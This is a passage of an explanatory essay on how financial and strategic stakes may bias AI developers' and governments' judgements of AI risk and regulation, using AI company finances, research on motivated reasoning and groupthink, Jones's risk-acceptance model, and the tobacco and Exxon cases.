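# How commercial and strategic stakes affect the acceptance of AI risk arguments and AI regulation

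## What do AI developers and governments stand to gain?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies sell access to general-purpose models, programs that write text and computer code, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable models. Many researchers and some developers warn that these systems could do serious harm, from help with cyberattacks to a loss of human control and, at the extreme, human extinction. A risk argument is an argument that AI is likely enough to cause serious harm to justify restraint or rules.

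People who judge arguments about AI risk often expect to gain or lose a great deal of money, power or status depending on how AI develops and is regulated. People have long asked whether such stakes distort judgement in industries such as tobacco, oil and banking. In AI, the sums are unusually large, and most of the money has not yet been made.

### Revenue, valuations and shares

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is easier to measure than its rival OpenAI, because it sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to publish a prospectus. Its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and came to $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. The company put its run rate at $81 billion at the end of October. A run rate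 stretches the revenue of a short recent period to a full year, so it is a projection and not an audited result. (Four times the third-quarter revenue would give about $68 billion.)

Anthropic (2026) reports that its share offering brought in about $93.5 billion and that a private sale to seven technology companies brought in another $26.0 billion. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including stock options, restricted stock and similar claims. The share price fell below the offer price within a week, but by 3 December it had climbed to a record that put the company's value at roughly $1.63 trillion, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

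OpenAI's figures are less firm. Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* relays a Wall Street Journal story, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI ended November with $50 billion in annualized revenue, about 20 percent below its internal target. The company valued itself at $852 billion in March, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, company behind ChatGPT, files for IPO* (2026). By September it was seeking a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, which it has since lowered to $1.25 trillion. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), citing the Financial Times and its unnamed sources, described a funding round of up to $20 billion that was still open on 1 December and a stock-market listing that had slipped to the first half of 2027. OpenAI has reportedly told investors to expect revenue of $35 billion for 2026 and $105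 billion for 2027.

Both companies still lose money on their operations. In their latest quarters, OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion, Exame reports, and Anthropic lost $567 million. Investors are betting that more capable models will keep arriving and that customers will keep buying them. Anthropic has also committed to spending $900.9 billion, mostly on computing capacity, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months of the end of September, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Many of the contracts require payment whether or not the company uses the capacity. A rule that delayed its next model by six months could therefore cost it more than six months of sales, because it would still have to pay for the data centres.

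Cloud providers and chipmakers also have a financial stake in AI developers. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and Google has committed up to $40 billion, while Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services and about $114.5 billion on Google's. Chipmakers such as Nvidia and Broadcom now own shares in Anthropic, which buys their products.

Employees hold shares too. Anthropic expects to owe about $3.8 billion in tax when it gives staff the stock it has promised them. If the tax rate is 40 percent, which is a guess, that stock is worth about $9.5 billion. Existing holders sold only about 2 percent of the shares in the public offering, so nearly all of their wealth still depends on the share price. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance investors' profit against the benefit of humanity, and an independent body elects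 most of its board. This structure weakens outside shareholders' control over the company, but it doesn't reduce the founders' and employees' own interest in the share price.

### Growth and power

The most visible gain for a government is economic growth. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the official second estimate. Fixed investment added 2.10 percentage points and trade subtracted 3.21, Freedom Bunker's *Q3 GDP Revised Sharply Higher To 4.3%* (2026) reports. How much of this growth comes from AI depends on what one counts. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, credits AI-related investment with about 1.3 points of recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). Analysts at Euler estimate that imports of AI equipment took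 about 1.5 points off third-quarter growth, and Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* concludes that AI is so far holding growth back.

That conclusion goes too far. Gross domestic product measures what a country produces at home. When a US company buys an imported server, statisticians add it under investment and subtract it under imports, so the purchase neither raises nor lowers GDP. The two estimates come from different firms and may not cover the same goods, but together they suggest that the building boom's direct net contribution to US output is small for now. The boom also lifts output indirectly. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* argues that richer households are spending some of their stock-market gains, so a collapse in AI shares would reduce consumption as well.

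The overall growth figure may matter more politically than what contributed to it. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that when the first estimate, 3.4 percent, came out in October, President Trump pointed reporters to the figures and said the country was "doing unbelievably well". A president who campaigns on growth has a reason to dislike rules that might slow the investment behind it.

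Besides economic growth, governments expect better weapons and intelligence analysis, an edge in attacking and defending computer networks, less dependence on foreign suppliers, and a say in the technical standards other countries adopt. These are gains relative to other states. Unlike wealth, which can grow in several countries at once, a military lead requires another country to be behind. This is why governments are drawn to the race argument, the claim that restraint is unsafe or pointless because a rival, usually China, would take the lead.

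### Belief, tolerance and conduct

A commercial or strategic stake in AI can change how likely someone thinks harm is, how much risk they will accept for the gain, and what they say and do about regulation. People often confuse these effects when they argue publicly about AI companies.

A financial stake in AI can change an executive's belief about its risks, her tolerance for them, or only her conduct. An executive might believe that her company's next few models carry a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. If she lowers that estimate to half a percent after several years of stock grants, without new evidence, the usual explanation would be motivated reasoning, which means searching for and weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants, generally without noticing. If she still thinks the chance is 5 percent but now accepts it for the sake of the wealth and medicine the models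 might bring, her tolerance for risk has risen. If she thinks 5 percent is far too high a risk but tells a legislative committee that the danger is science fiction, she is engaging in strategic denial, which means publicly disputing a risk one privately believes to be real.

Only the executive who has talked herself down to half a percent is necessarily mistaken about the facts, so better evidence might correct her. It would do little for the one who knows the odds and accepts them, because she disagrees with her critics about what is worth risking and who gets to decide. The executive who lies to the committee doesn't need more evidence, but testimony under oath or access to internal documents might change what she says.

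A company's opposition to a particular law doesn't establish any of the three, since the law may be badly drafted. Outsiders can still observe the company's conduct, which takes some standard forms. A company can make a voluntary commitment, a safety promise that no law compels and that it can withdraw. It can ask for preemption, meaning a national law or order that overrides state laws. Whether this weakens the rules depends on what the national law contains. Over time, an industry may achieve regulatory capture, in which it shapes the rules or the regulators to serve itself at the public's expense. Political spending is one way to do this.

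A commercial stake also doesn't necessarily stop developers from disclosing AI's risks. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders in its prospectus that its work on more advanced models "could further increase the risk that our models cause harm", Prothom Alo reports. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is weak evidence of candour. But the case does show that a developer can acknowledge the danger publicly and raise more than $90 billion in the same week.

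### Harm that falls on others

A company can hold accurate beliefs and still take risks that are bad for everyone else, because the harm falls on people other than those who decide and profit. Economists call this an externality.

A hypothetical company expects to gain $100 billion from a new system that has a 1 percent chance of causing $50 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $500 billion, five times the gain. But courts cannot collect more than the company owns. If its assets are worth $1 trillion, its expected loss is 1 percent of that, or $10 billion. The company can therefore expect to come out $90 billion ahead by going forward, even though society, counting only the gain and the harm, can expect to come out $400 billion behind.

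This company can expect to profit from any system whose chance of disaster is below 10 percent, the point at which the expected loss of its $1 trillion reaches $100 billion. If it had to bear the full harm, the chance would have to be below 0.2 percent. The wide range of risks between those two figures is worth taking for the company but not for the world, and the company can know exactly where in that range it stands.

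The sum also leaves out the benefit to customers, who usually get more from a product than they pay for it. If the hypothetical system were worth another $500 billion to its users, launching it would be a good bet for society after all. The company's profit is a poor guide to whether the risk is worth taking, because the largest gains and losses fall on other people, but an externality doesn't by itself prove that the company is taking too much risk. Governments have a milder version of the same problem, since they answer to their own citizens and an AI catastrophe could also harm people in other countries.

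### When accepting the risk can be reasonable

Someone who counted everyone's gains and losses might still take the gamble. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has worked out when they should. He told SIEPR, the university's institute for economic policy research, that the developers he has watched think AI could be both more important than electricity and more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

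Jones (2023) starts *The A.I. Dilemma* with the choice of how many years, T, to run a powerful AI. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, which he sets at 10 percent a year, five times the long-run US rate. Each year there is also a probability δ that everyone dies. After T years, consumption per person has grown from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). A planner who cares about everyone chooses the T that maximizes survival probability times well-being, e^(−δT)·u(c), where u(c) is the well-being a person gets from a year at consumption c and being dead counts as zero.

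Another year of AI is worth it as long as δ·v(c) is no greater than g, where δ is the yearly risk and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. (Formally, v(c) is u(c) divided by c times the marginal utility of consumption.) Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts yearly consumption at about $40,000 a person, which makes v about 6 today. If g is 10 percent and the yearly risk is 1 percent, the planner keeps using AI until v reaches 10. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the stopping point is 5. Today's v is already higher than that, so the planner never switches the AI on.

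How long v, the value of life, takes to climb from 6 to 10 depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists express with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. v then rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, about 55, before the planner stops. That takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much well-being as the one before, and well-being approaches a ceiling. If today's consumption is set at 1, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption, and reaches 10 when c is about 1.57. The planner stops after four and a half years, at a 4 percent risk of extinction. When γ is 3, the figures are 2.4 years and 2 percent.

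Jones says that his yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent are made up, so a second version of the model does without them. It treats the danger as a single gamble at the moment of adoption and asks for the largest chance of extinction worth accepting. It also lets AI do more than raise consumption. In one case it halves the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and in another it delivers unlimited consumption at once. Jones's cutoffs are these:

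| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or more, going from 10 percent growth to infinite wealth barely raises the acceptable risk, because extra wealth soon adds little to people's well-being. Longer life raises it about sixfold when γ is 2, and more when γ is 3. As Jones puts it, years of life gained through medicine and years lost through extinction are in the same units, and extra years don't lose value the way extra wealth does. So in this argument, the promise to cure cancer justifies far more risk than the promise of wealth.

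The cutoffs are also sensitive to other assumptions. If the planner hardly discounts the future and AI brings unlimited consumption but does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk at γ = 3 falls to 0.9 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, it jumps to 91 percent. One might take that last figure as a reason to distrust the set-up rather than as advice. Jones lists safety research among the model's omissions. It might lower the risk, in which case waiting could be better. In the model, a 10 percent chance of extinction is also no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower every number in the table.

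Even so, the model is a serious argument that two people can agree on the danger and reasonably disagree about whether to proceed. It fits the actual developers less well. In Jones's account, the poor have the most to gain from extra consumption and the rich should be much less willing to gamble their lives for it, so people made wealthy by AI shares ought to be among the more cautious. If they aren't, something besides consumption must explain it, such as the hope of longer life, a desire for influence, or a lower estimate of the danger. Jones's planner also counts every death in full, while the company in the invented example counted only a fiftieth of the harm. A developer who accepts a 4 percent risk because the model allows it is relying on the planner's answer without having the planner's incentives, and would still need to show that the cures can't wait for a few more years of safety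 work.

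## How can a stake change what people believe?

People who profit from AI might rate its dangers lower than outsiders do for at least four reasons. They may have talked themselves into believing the dangers are small (motivated reasoning). They may be lying (strategic denial). They may have been less worried than other people before they took the job, while more worried people stayed away or left (a selection effect). Or they may keep their doubts quiet because their colleagues punish doubt. An outsider hears the same low estimate in each case and needs other evidence to tell which reason applies.

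### Motivated reasoning

The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people who want a particular conclusion still try to be rational. They look for a justification that would convince a neutral observer, and if they can't find one, they accept the conclusion they didn't want. Their search is biased because they recall facts and choose rules of inference that support the conclusion they want. They don't notice that they would have found other facts and rules if they had wanted the opposite.

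Kunda and two colleagues led some people to think that introversion is desirable and others to think that extraversion is. Those led to admire introversion recalled more memories of behaving like introverts, and did so faster. But in both groups, the extraverts still described themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did. Wanting to be introverted changed how people saw themselves only as far as they could support the change with memories.

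The same thing can happen with statistics. Kunda describes an experiment by Ginossar and Trope in which a witness to a hit-and-run accident says the car was green. People asked how likely this is usually ignore how common green cars are, which is a mistake. When the experimenters told people to answer as the lawyer for the company that owned the green cars, they stopped making the mistake, and gave much lower estimates when green cars were rare. They had found a perfectly good rule when it suited their client. (They may also just have thought harder, as Kunda concedes, since the experiment could not separate the two.)

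Careful thought doesn't remove the bias. In another study, people read a detailed account of research linking caffeine to a disease. Those with a reason to dislike the result named fewer strengths in the research and rated its methods as less sound. They were reading closely, since they still recognised which parts of the method were stronger and which were weaker, but they rated all of them lower. A technically expert executive could likewise read the research on AI risk closely and still underrate it.

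People show less of several common biases if they learn, before seeing the evidence, that they will have to justify their judgements to others. Telling them afterwards has no effect. An AI company that wanted an honest risk assessment would therefore do better to name its outside reviewers before testing begins than to send them a finished report.

If evidence limits wishful belief, wishful belief should be most common where evidence is thin. People are more inclined to think themselves above average on vague traits than on well-defined ones, and less inclined to do so when an experimenter gives them a specific definition. An executive who has watched her model break into computers would struggle to persuade herself that it can't. She could more easily believe what she wants about the probability that a future model will escape human control, because there are no past cases to count and no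 agreed way to calculate it. Someone who wants to say half a percent and someone who wants to say 10 percent can both find respectable arguments.

### The objection from prior beliefs

Many experiments that seem to show motivated reasoning can also be explained by what people believed beforehand. An early study found that smokers were less persuaded than non-smokers by the US Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking. The smokers may have wanted to reject the report, but they may also have thought smoking was fairly safe before they read it, and someone who already has grounds to doubt a claim will reasonably need more convincing. Kunda recounts how critics raised this objection to the whole field in the 1970s, and Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have more recently raised it about experiments on political belief.

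Differences in prior beliefs alone can keep people far apart, even when they see the same evidence. Suppose one AI researcher puts the chance of a disaster at 20 percent and another puts it at 2 percent. They then see a new test result that is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise a probability, the first researcher should move to about 43 percent and the second to about 6 percent. The second has moved by far fewer percentage points and ends up far less worried, though self-interest played no part in her reasoning. If she works for an AI company and the first doesn't, an observer could easily attribute the difference to her salary.

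Kunda tried to get around the problem with an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, though they had presumably heard the same things about caffeine. Women also showed no difference when the article described the danger as minor. So the doubters were those who faced serious harm if the article was right. This is better evidence than the smoking study, but it relies on the men and women having started with similar beliefs.

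Researchers can test more cleanly whether a stake changes beliefs by assigning stakes at random, because the groups then have no reason to differ in their prior beliefs. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) did this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, using a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. They assigned each participant to the side of the plaintiff or the defendant. All participants read the same case materials, predicted what a judge would award, and tried to negotiate a settlement with someone on the other side. The plaintiffs predicted higher awards than the defendants did.

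In another version of the experiment, where people learned their side only after reading the materials, the gap between their predictions was smaller and more pairs settled. This suggests that much of the distortion happens while people take in the evidence, and that people who have already read it without a side to defend are harder to sway. In their review *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) conclude that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information and is an important reason why negotiations fail. They also found a self-serving bias in real pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. That evidence is weaker on its own, because the negotiators were not randomly assigned to sides and what they said about fairness may have been a tactic.

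The economist Roland Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, describes further experiments that deal with the objection. Mayraz assigned people to be buyers or sellers at a future price and rewarded them for forecasting that price accurately. Their forecasts still varied with whether they stood to gain from a high price or a low one. Eil and Rao instead measured prior beliefs. They asked people how they ranked in intelligence or looks before and after several rounds of accurate information, and compared the changes in belief with Bayes' rule. People responded to good news roughly as the rule prescribes, but too little to bad news. The bias disappeared when the rank was a random number unrelated to any personal quality.

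There is some evidence from professionals too. Choi and Lou, whom Bénabou also cites, studied a large group of mutual fund managers. Managers traded more aggressively on their own judgement after a year of beating the market, but didn't become noticeably less aggressive after a year of losing to it, though their clients' money and their own careers were at risk.

Since nobody can assign shares in AI companies at random, the next best way to test whether owning them changes people's estimates of the danger is to ask the same people before they receive shares and again some years later, and to compare them with similar people who never received any. One could also look at how a company treats good and bad news about safety. If two tests were equally sound, the company might still accept a reassuring result at once but check an alarming one three times. Its staff's prior beliefs could explain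 some of that difference, but they would be a poor explanation if the staff had written down before the tests that either result was equally likely.

### Who joins and who leaves

A stake can also change the average belief in a company without changing anyone's mind. In a hypothetical group of 100 AI researchers, 50 think the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent and 50 think it is 2 percent, so the average is 11 percent. AI companies offer all of them jobs, and 10 of the more worried researchers and 30 of the less worried ones accept. The average is then 6.5 percent among the 40 who joined and 14 percent among the 60 who declined. If surveyed, the researchers in industry would on average put the risk at less than half the level given by those outside it, even though none of them had reasoned badly or lied.

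The gap can widen over time. If five of the ten worried employees later resign, the average among those who remain falls to about 4.6 percent, again without anyone changing their mind. Promotion could lower the average among senior staff in the same way, if people who never ask to delay a launch rise fastest.

Selection can also work in the other direction. A company that presents itself as the careful one might attract 30 of the worried researchers and only 10 of the others, for an average of 15.5 percent, compared with 11 percent in the whole profession. That wouldn't prove that its staff are unaffected by their shares, because the shares could later lower the average to 13 percent and it would still be above the profession's.

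A survey that compares company researchers with academics on a single date can't show whether a difference between them comes from selection or motivated reasoning. That requires following individuals over time. If selection explains the whole difference, each person's estimate of AI risk should stay about where it was when she was hired, apart from changes shared by her former colleagues outside the company. If her estimate falls after she joins and theirs doesn't, something about the job is changing her mind, although it might be better information rather than the money. The study also has to include people who leave, because otherwise it will miss those who left after becoming worried.

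Selection leaves decisions about what to build to a group whose views differ from the profession's. The stake has helped shape that group, because high pay and shares appeal most to people who expect to enjoy them with a clear conscience. This doesn't settle who is right, and the 2 percent group may have the better arguments.

### When denial spreads through a group

People also take their beliefs from those around them. The psychologist Irving Janis studied disastrous policy decisions such as the Bay of Pigs invasion and found a cluster of symptoms he called "groupthink", including pressure on dissenters, self-censorship and an illusion that everyone agrees. Bénabou built a mathematical model to explain when groupthink can sustain itself. In his model everyone sees the same news, so nobody is copying a colleague who might know more. People deny bad news so that they can keep looking forward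 to a good future and avoid dreading a bad one.

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. The members of a team have to decide whether to keep working on a joint project, which has a 90 percent chance of being sound. If everyone works on it, each member gains 10 if the project is sound and loses 20 if it is unsound. Half of each member's gain or loss depends on her own work and half on her colleagues' work. She also loses 1 by working. Her hope or dread beforehand counts 0.9 times as much as the result she expects.

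Bad news now shows that the project is unsound. A member who ignores it will keep working and end up 11 worse off, 1 from the effort and 10 from her own half of the loss. In return, she feels hopeful for a while. The value of that hope depends on what her colleagues do.

If her colleagues accept the news, they stop working, and accepting it herself means facing a result of zero. Ignoring it would let her look forward to 10. Multiplied by 0.9, that is worth 9 to her, which is less than 11, so she accepts the news too. If her colleagues ignore the news, they keep working and will cost her 10 whatever she does, so accepting it means dreading a loss she can't prevent. If she ignores it too, she can expect a gain of 7, which is 90 percent of 10 minus 10 percent of 20. She can't expect the full 10 because she knows that people in this team would remember the news as good either way. Going from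 minus 10 to plus 7 is an improvement of 17. Multiplied by 0.9, that is worth 15.3 to her, which is more than 11, so she ignores the news as well.

The same people with the same stakes can thus settle into either honesty or denial, and either state sustains itself. Bénabou calls the mechanism "Mutually Assured Delusion". It works only if colleagues do harm by persisting with the project when the news is bad. If the project were still worth something to the team at that point, their persistence would make the truth easier to bear, and each person's denial would give the others less reason to deny it too. Denial can therefore reinforce itself at a bank that has staked its survival on house prices, but not at one that makes ordinary mortgages and faces a mild recession.

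In Bénabou's model, denial spreads most easily in ventures with a large likely gain and a small chance of disaster, and among people who can't easily leave. Frontier AI companies fit the first condition well but the second only in part. Employees hold a great deal of stock in their employer, but a skilled AI engineer can find another job in a week. Changing jobs wouldn't protect anyone from a worldwide catastrophe, however, and Bénabou mentions global warming as a case where each person depends on everyone else's judgement. His model also implies that subordinates take their beliefs from their leaders, because a leader's mistakes harm subordinates more than subordinates' mistakes harm the leader.

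This remains a theory. Bénabou cites official inquiries and case studies, from the space shuttle accidents to Enron, but says that no one had yet formally studied motivated belief at the level of a whole firm. The theory also describes people who sincerely believe what their group believes. In some groups, many people privately doubt the group's view, but each thinks they are alone. An anonymous survey would reveal these doubters, because their answers would differ from what they say in meetings. Interviews with former employees might also reveal them, if the former employees are free to talk. Neither method would uncover a shared delusion. To detect one, researchers would have to compare beliefs inside the company with those of similar people whose fortunes depend less on it, or see whether opinion throughout the firm shifts soon after the chief executive's does.

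The model also gives companies a reason to protect dissenters early. Before any bad news arrives, everyone can see the value of whistle-blower rules and of someone whose job is to argue the other side, but afterward the whole group may prefer to silence whoever brings the news up.

### Were they lying or wrong?

Strategic denial means publicly denying what one privately believes, so the best evidence of it is a record of the private belief. Lawsuits and leaks revealed such records from tobacco and oil companies. Where there are no documents, how people handle their own money may show what they believe.

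*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) applies this idea to the bankers who turned home loans into securities before the crash of 2008. It tests the common assumption that they knew house prices were about to collapse and kept selling anyway. If they knew, they should have protected themselves against losses on their own homes. The study compares 400 mid-level managers, picked from the registration list of the industry's main conference in 2006, with 400 stock analysts who didn't follow homebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't practise real estate law. It uses public records to trace every home these 1,200 people owned between 2000 and 2010.

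The managers were no quicker to sell than the analysts or lawyers during the boom years of 2004 to 2006. In 2005, managers who already owned a home made about 12 purchases of a second home or a more expensive one per 100 owners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. The difference from the analysts remained after adjusting for age and for how many people already owned several homes, but the difference from the lawyers was too small to be sure of. The gap between managers and analysts was wider in Southern California, where the bubble was larger, than in New York.

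Cheng and colleagues calculated each person's return on their homes plus a hypothetical cash account. By the end of 2010, the managers' return was 4.5 percentage points lower than the analysts'. Managers at firms that issued the securities, whom one would most suspect of knowing better, did worse than managers at firms that bought them.

The managers seem not to have expected a crash, even if they bought bigger houses because they were richer. Their average recorded income rose by 37 percent between the early 2000s and the boom, compared with 16 percent for the analysts. But someone who expected a crash in her own industry would have treated that money as temporary and bought a cheaper house relative to her income, and there is little sign that the managers did. Many sold the homes again in 2007 and 2008, apparently often because they had lost their jobs.

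This evidence suggests that the managers were sincerely wrong about house prices, but it doesn't clear the industry of deceit. Lawsuits have uncovered e-mails in which bankers called their own products garbage. The managers weren't subprime borrowers themselves, so their own housing choices are weak evidence of what they thought of subprime loans. The study also had no data on whether any of them had bet against housing in other ways, although that was hard to do. A banker could know that a particular bundle of loans was bad and still believe that prices would never fall across the whole country at once. According to Bénabou, Foote and colleagues found something similar among bank analysts, who understood fairly well what a fall in prices would do to their securities but thought such a fall very unlikely.

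The study also can't show why the managers were wrong. They may have deceived themselves, picked up their optimism from colleagues, or gone into mortgage finance because they were already optimistic about housing. It may also be that no one with their information could have spotted the bubble.

AI employees' finances could similarly show what they believe about some risks. If an executive says publicly that AI stocks are fairly priced but sells every share she can, her sales are a reason to ask whether she means it. The method fails for the worst risks. A banker who foresaw the housing crash could protect himself by selling his house, but an engineer who expects human extinction can't protect himself by selling anything, so he might as well keep his shares in case he is wrong.

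## What did tobacco, oil and finance companies do, and does AI resemble them?

Critics of AI companies often compare them to cigarette makers, who denied for decades that smoking causes cancer, and some also compare them to oil companies and banks. The tobacco companies' internal papers show beyond reasonable doubt that their denial was strategic. The case against Exxon is strong, but there is less evidence of what individual executives believed. Many people who fought financial regulation seem to have been sincere but wrong.

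### Tobacco

Two studies linking cigarettes to lung cancer alarmed the American tobacco industry in 1953. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, the chief executives of all but one of the major companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York on 15 December to plan a response. (Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* dates the meeting to the 14th.) Brandt's *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* recounts that the executives turned to Hill & Knowlton, already the country's most influential public relations firm. In a memo of 24 December, the firm described the cancer studies as "a serious problem of public relations".

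John W. Hill, who ran Hill & Knowlton, persuaded tobacco executives to fund science rather than shun it, because they could use it to sow doubt, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. The companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which Hill & Knowlton ran. They announced it on 4 January 1954 in an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", which appeared in more than 400 newspapers. In it, they said they believed their products were not injurious to health, promised money for research, and called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business".

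Some of the executives may have meant this in 1954. The studies were new, and men who had sold cigarettes all their lives had good reason to hope that the scientists were mistaken. Their use of the committee is harder to excuse. In 1963 Covington & Burling, a law firm that worked for the industry, described most of the committee's research as "not designed to specifically test the anti-cigarette theory", according to Tobacco Tactics. An executive who thought cigarettes were safe should have been eager for that test, since evidence of their safety would have been worth a great deal of money to him.

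According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested, the companies' own research had meanwhile confirmed that smoking was harmful. In 1969 an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote that "Doubt is our product", because it was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, called the research committee "a sophisticated public relations vehicle" and ruled that the major companies had broken racketeering law by conspiring for decades to deceive the public about smoking.

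The historian Allan Brandt argues in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (2012) that the tobacco industry produced scientific uncertainty as a strategy. He was a witness in that case, so he isn't neutral, but Kessler also had the companies' own papers and heard their defence. Philip Morris, the largest of the companies, did not publicly acknowledge the medical consensus that smoking causes lung cancer until October 1999, nearly 46 years after the meeting at the Plaza.

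The companies also made promises they didn't expect to work. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document written for a major UK-based tobacco company. The document shows the industry knew its voluntary agreements on labels and marketing were ineffective. The industry promoted them anyway to head off binding rules and gain access to governments.

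Bommasani and colleagues report that when the US government acted in 1966, tobacco companies lobbied for a single line on each packet warning that smoking may be hazardous. The companies fought stronger proposals, including a South Dakota bill that would have required a skull and crossbones. The weak federal rule then overrode states' attempts to go further, an early example of preemption helping an industry.

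### Exxon's forecasts

The oil industry also had early warnings. In 1968 the Stanford Research Institute told the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main US trade association, that rising carbon dioxide could warm the planet, melt ice caps and raise sea levels. In 1980 an engineer, John Laurmann, warned one of the association's task forces that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Bommasani and colleagues recount that six months later the association published a booklet that played down the danger and misrepresented what prominent scientists thought.

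Forecasts by a company's own scientists are better evidence of what its executives believed than warnings from outside. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) checked how good Exxon's forecasts were. Of the 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers it examined, 12 projected future temperatures. These 12 dated from 1977 to 2003 and contained 16 projections. Exxon's scientists had produced 12 of the projections with models they built or ran themselves, usually with academics, and had taken the other four from other researchers.

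They compared each projection with the temperatures later measured up to 2019, or up to the projection's last year if that came sooner. The simplest comparison is between predicted and actual warming per decade. But a model could fail this test just because it misjudged how much coal and oil people would burn, even if its physics was right. To allow for this, Supran and colleagues also calculated how much warming each model implied for a doubling of carbon dioxide:

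implied warming = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in temperature and ΔF is the change in forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, in watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts per square metre. Where a document gave only concentrations, the forcing was estimated as 5.35 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of final to initial concentration. For example, a 10 percent rise in carbon dioxide adds about 0.5 watts per square metre.

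They counted a projection as consistent with the measurements if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between them included zero. Ten of the 16 projections passed this test for warming per decade, and 12 passed for implied warming. If scenarios drawn on the same graph count as one projection, the results are ten out of 12 and nine out of 12, respectively. The widely quoted claim that Exxon's forecasts were "63 to 83 percent" accurate refers to the share of projections that passed, not to how close the projected temperatures were to the measured ones.

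A vague forecast passes that kind of test more easily than a precise one, so Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its errors with those of a forecast of no warming. A perfect projection scores 100 percent, and one that does worse than the no-warming forecast scores below zero. Exxon's projections of warming over time averaged 67 percent, and the models its scientists built or ran averaged 72 percent. Eighteen projections by academic and government scientists averaged 69 percent. Exxon's scientists expected an average of about 0.20°C of warming per decade, and the outside scientists expected 0.19°C. Exxon's earliest projection, from 1977, was poor and forecast too much warming.

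The company's public statements often contradicted this work:

| Subject | What Exxon's scientists reported internally | What the company or its chief executive said publicly |
|---|---|---|
| A coming ice age | 1977: carbon dioxide would make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years | 1997: some of today's "prophets of doom" had predicted a new ice age in the 1970s |
| When human-caused warming would be detectable | 1979–1985: around 2000, give or take five years | 2004: scientific uncertainty still limited attempts to determine the human role |
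| Carbon dioxide at 600 parts per million instead of 450 | 1982: about 1.3°C more warming | 2015: nobody really knew, because the models "simply are not that good" |

An Exxon memo from 1988 set out a plan to "emphasize the uncertainty" in climate science, although the company's own scientists were hardly more uncertain than independent academics. Their projections had an average margin of error of 21 percent, compared with 16 percent for the academics, and Exxon's margin was still narrow enough to rule out the possibility that people were causing no warming. A later addition to Supran (2017), a study of what the company wrote in private and in public, examined 1,448 advertisements. The Mobil and ExxonMobil advertisements about global warming from 1989 to 2004 overwhelmingly expressed doubt that it was real and caused by people.

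ExxonMobil rejects the accusation. According to Scientific American, its spokesman Todd Spitler said in 2023 that the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, and that its researchers had written nearly 150 papers, including more than 50 peer-reviewed ones available to the public. He also accused critics of recasting "well-intended, internal policy debates" as a disinformation campaign, Common Dreams reports. In *Understanding the #ExxonKnew controversy* (2021), the company blamed the controversy on activists who, it said, had paid for news stories and flawed academic reports. ExxonMobil also won a trial in New York in 2019 over whether it had misled investors.

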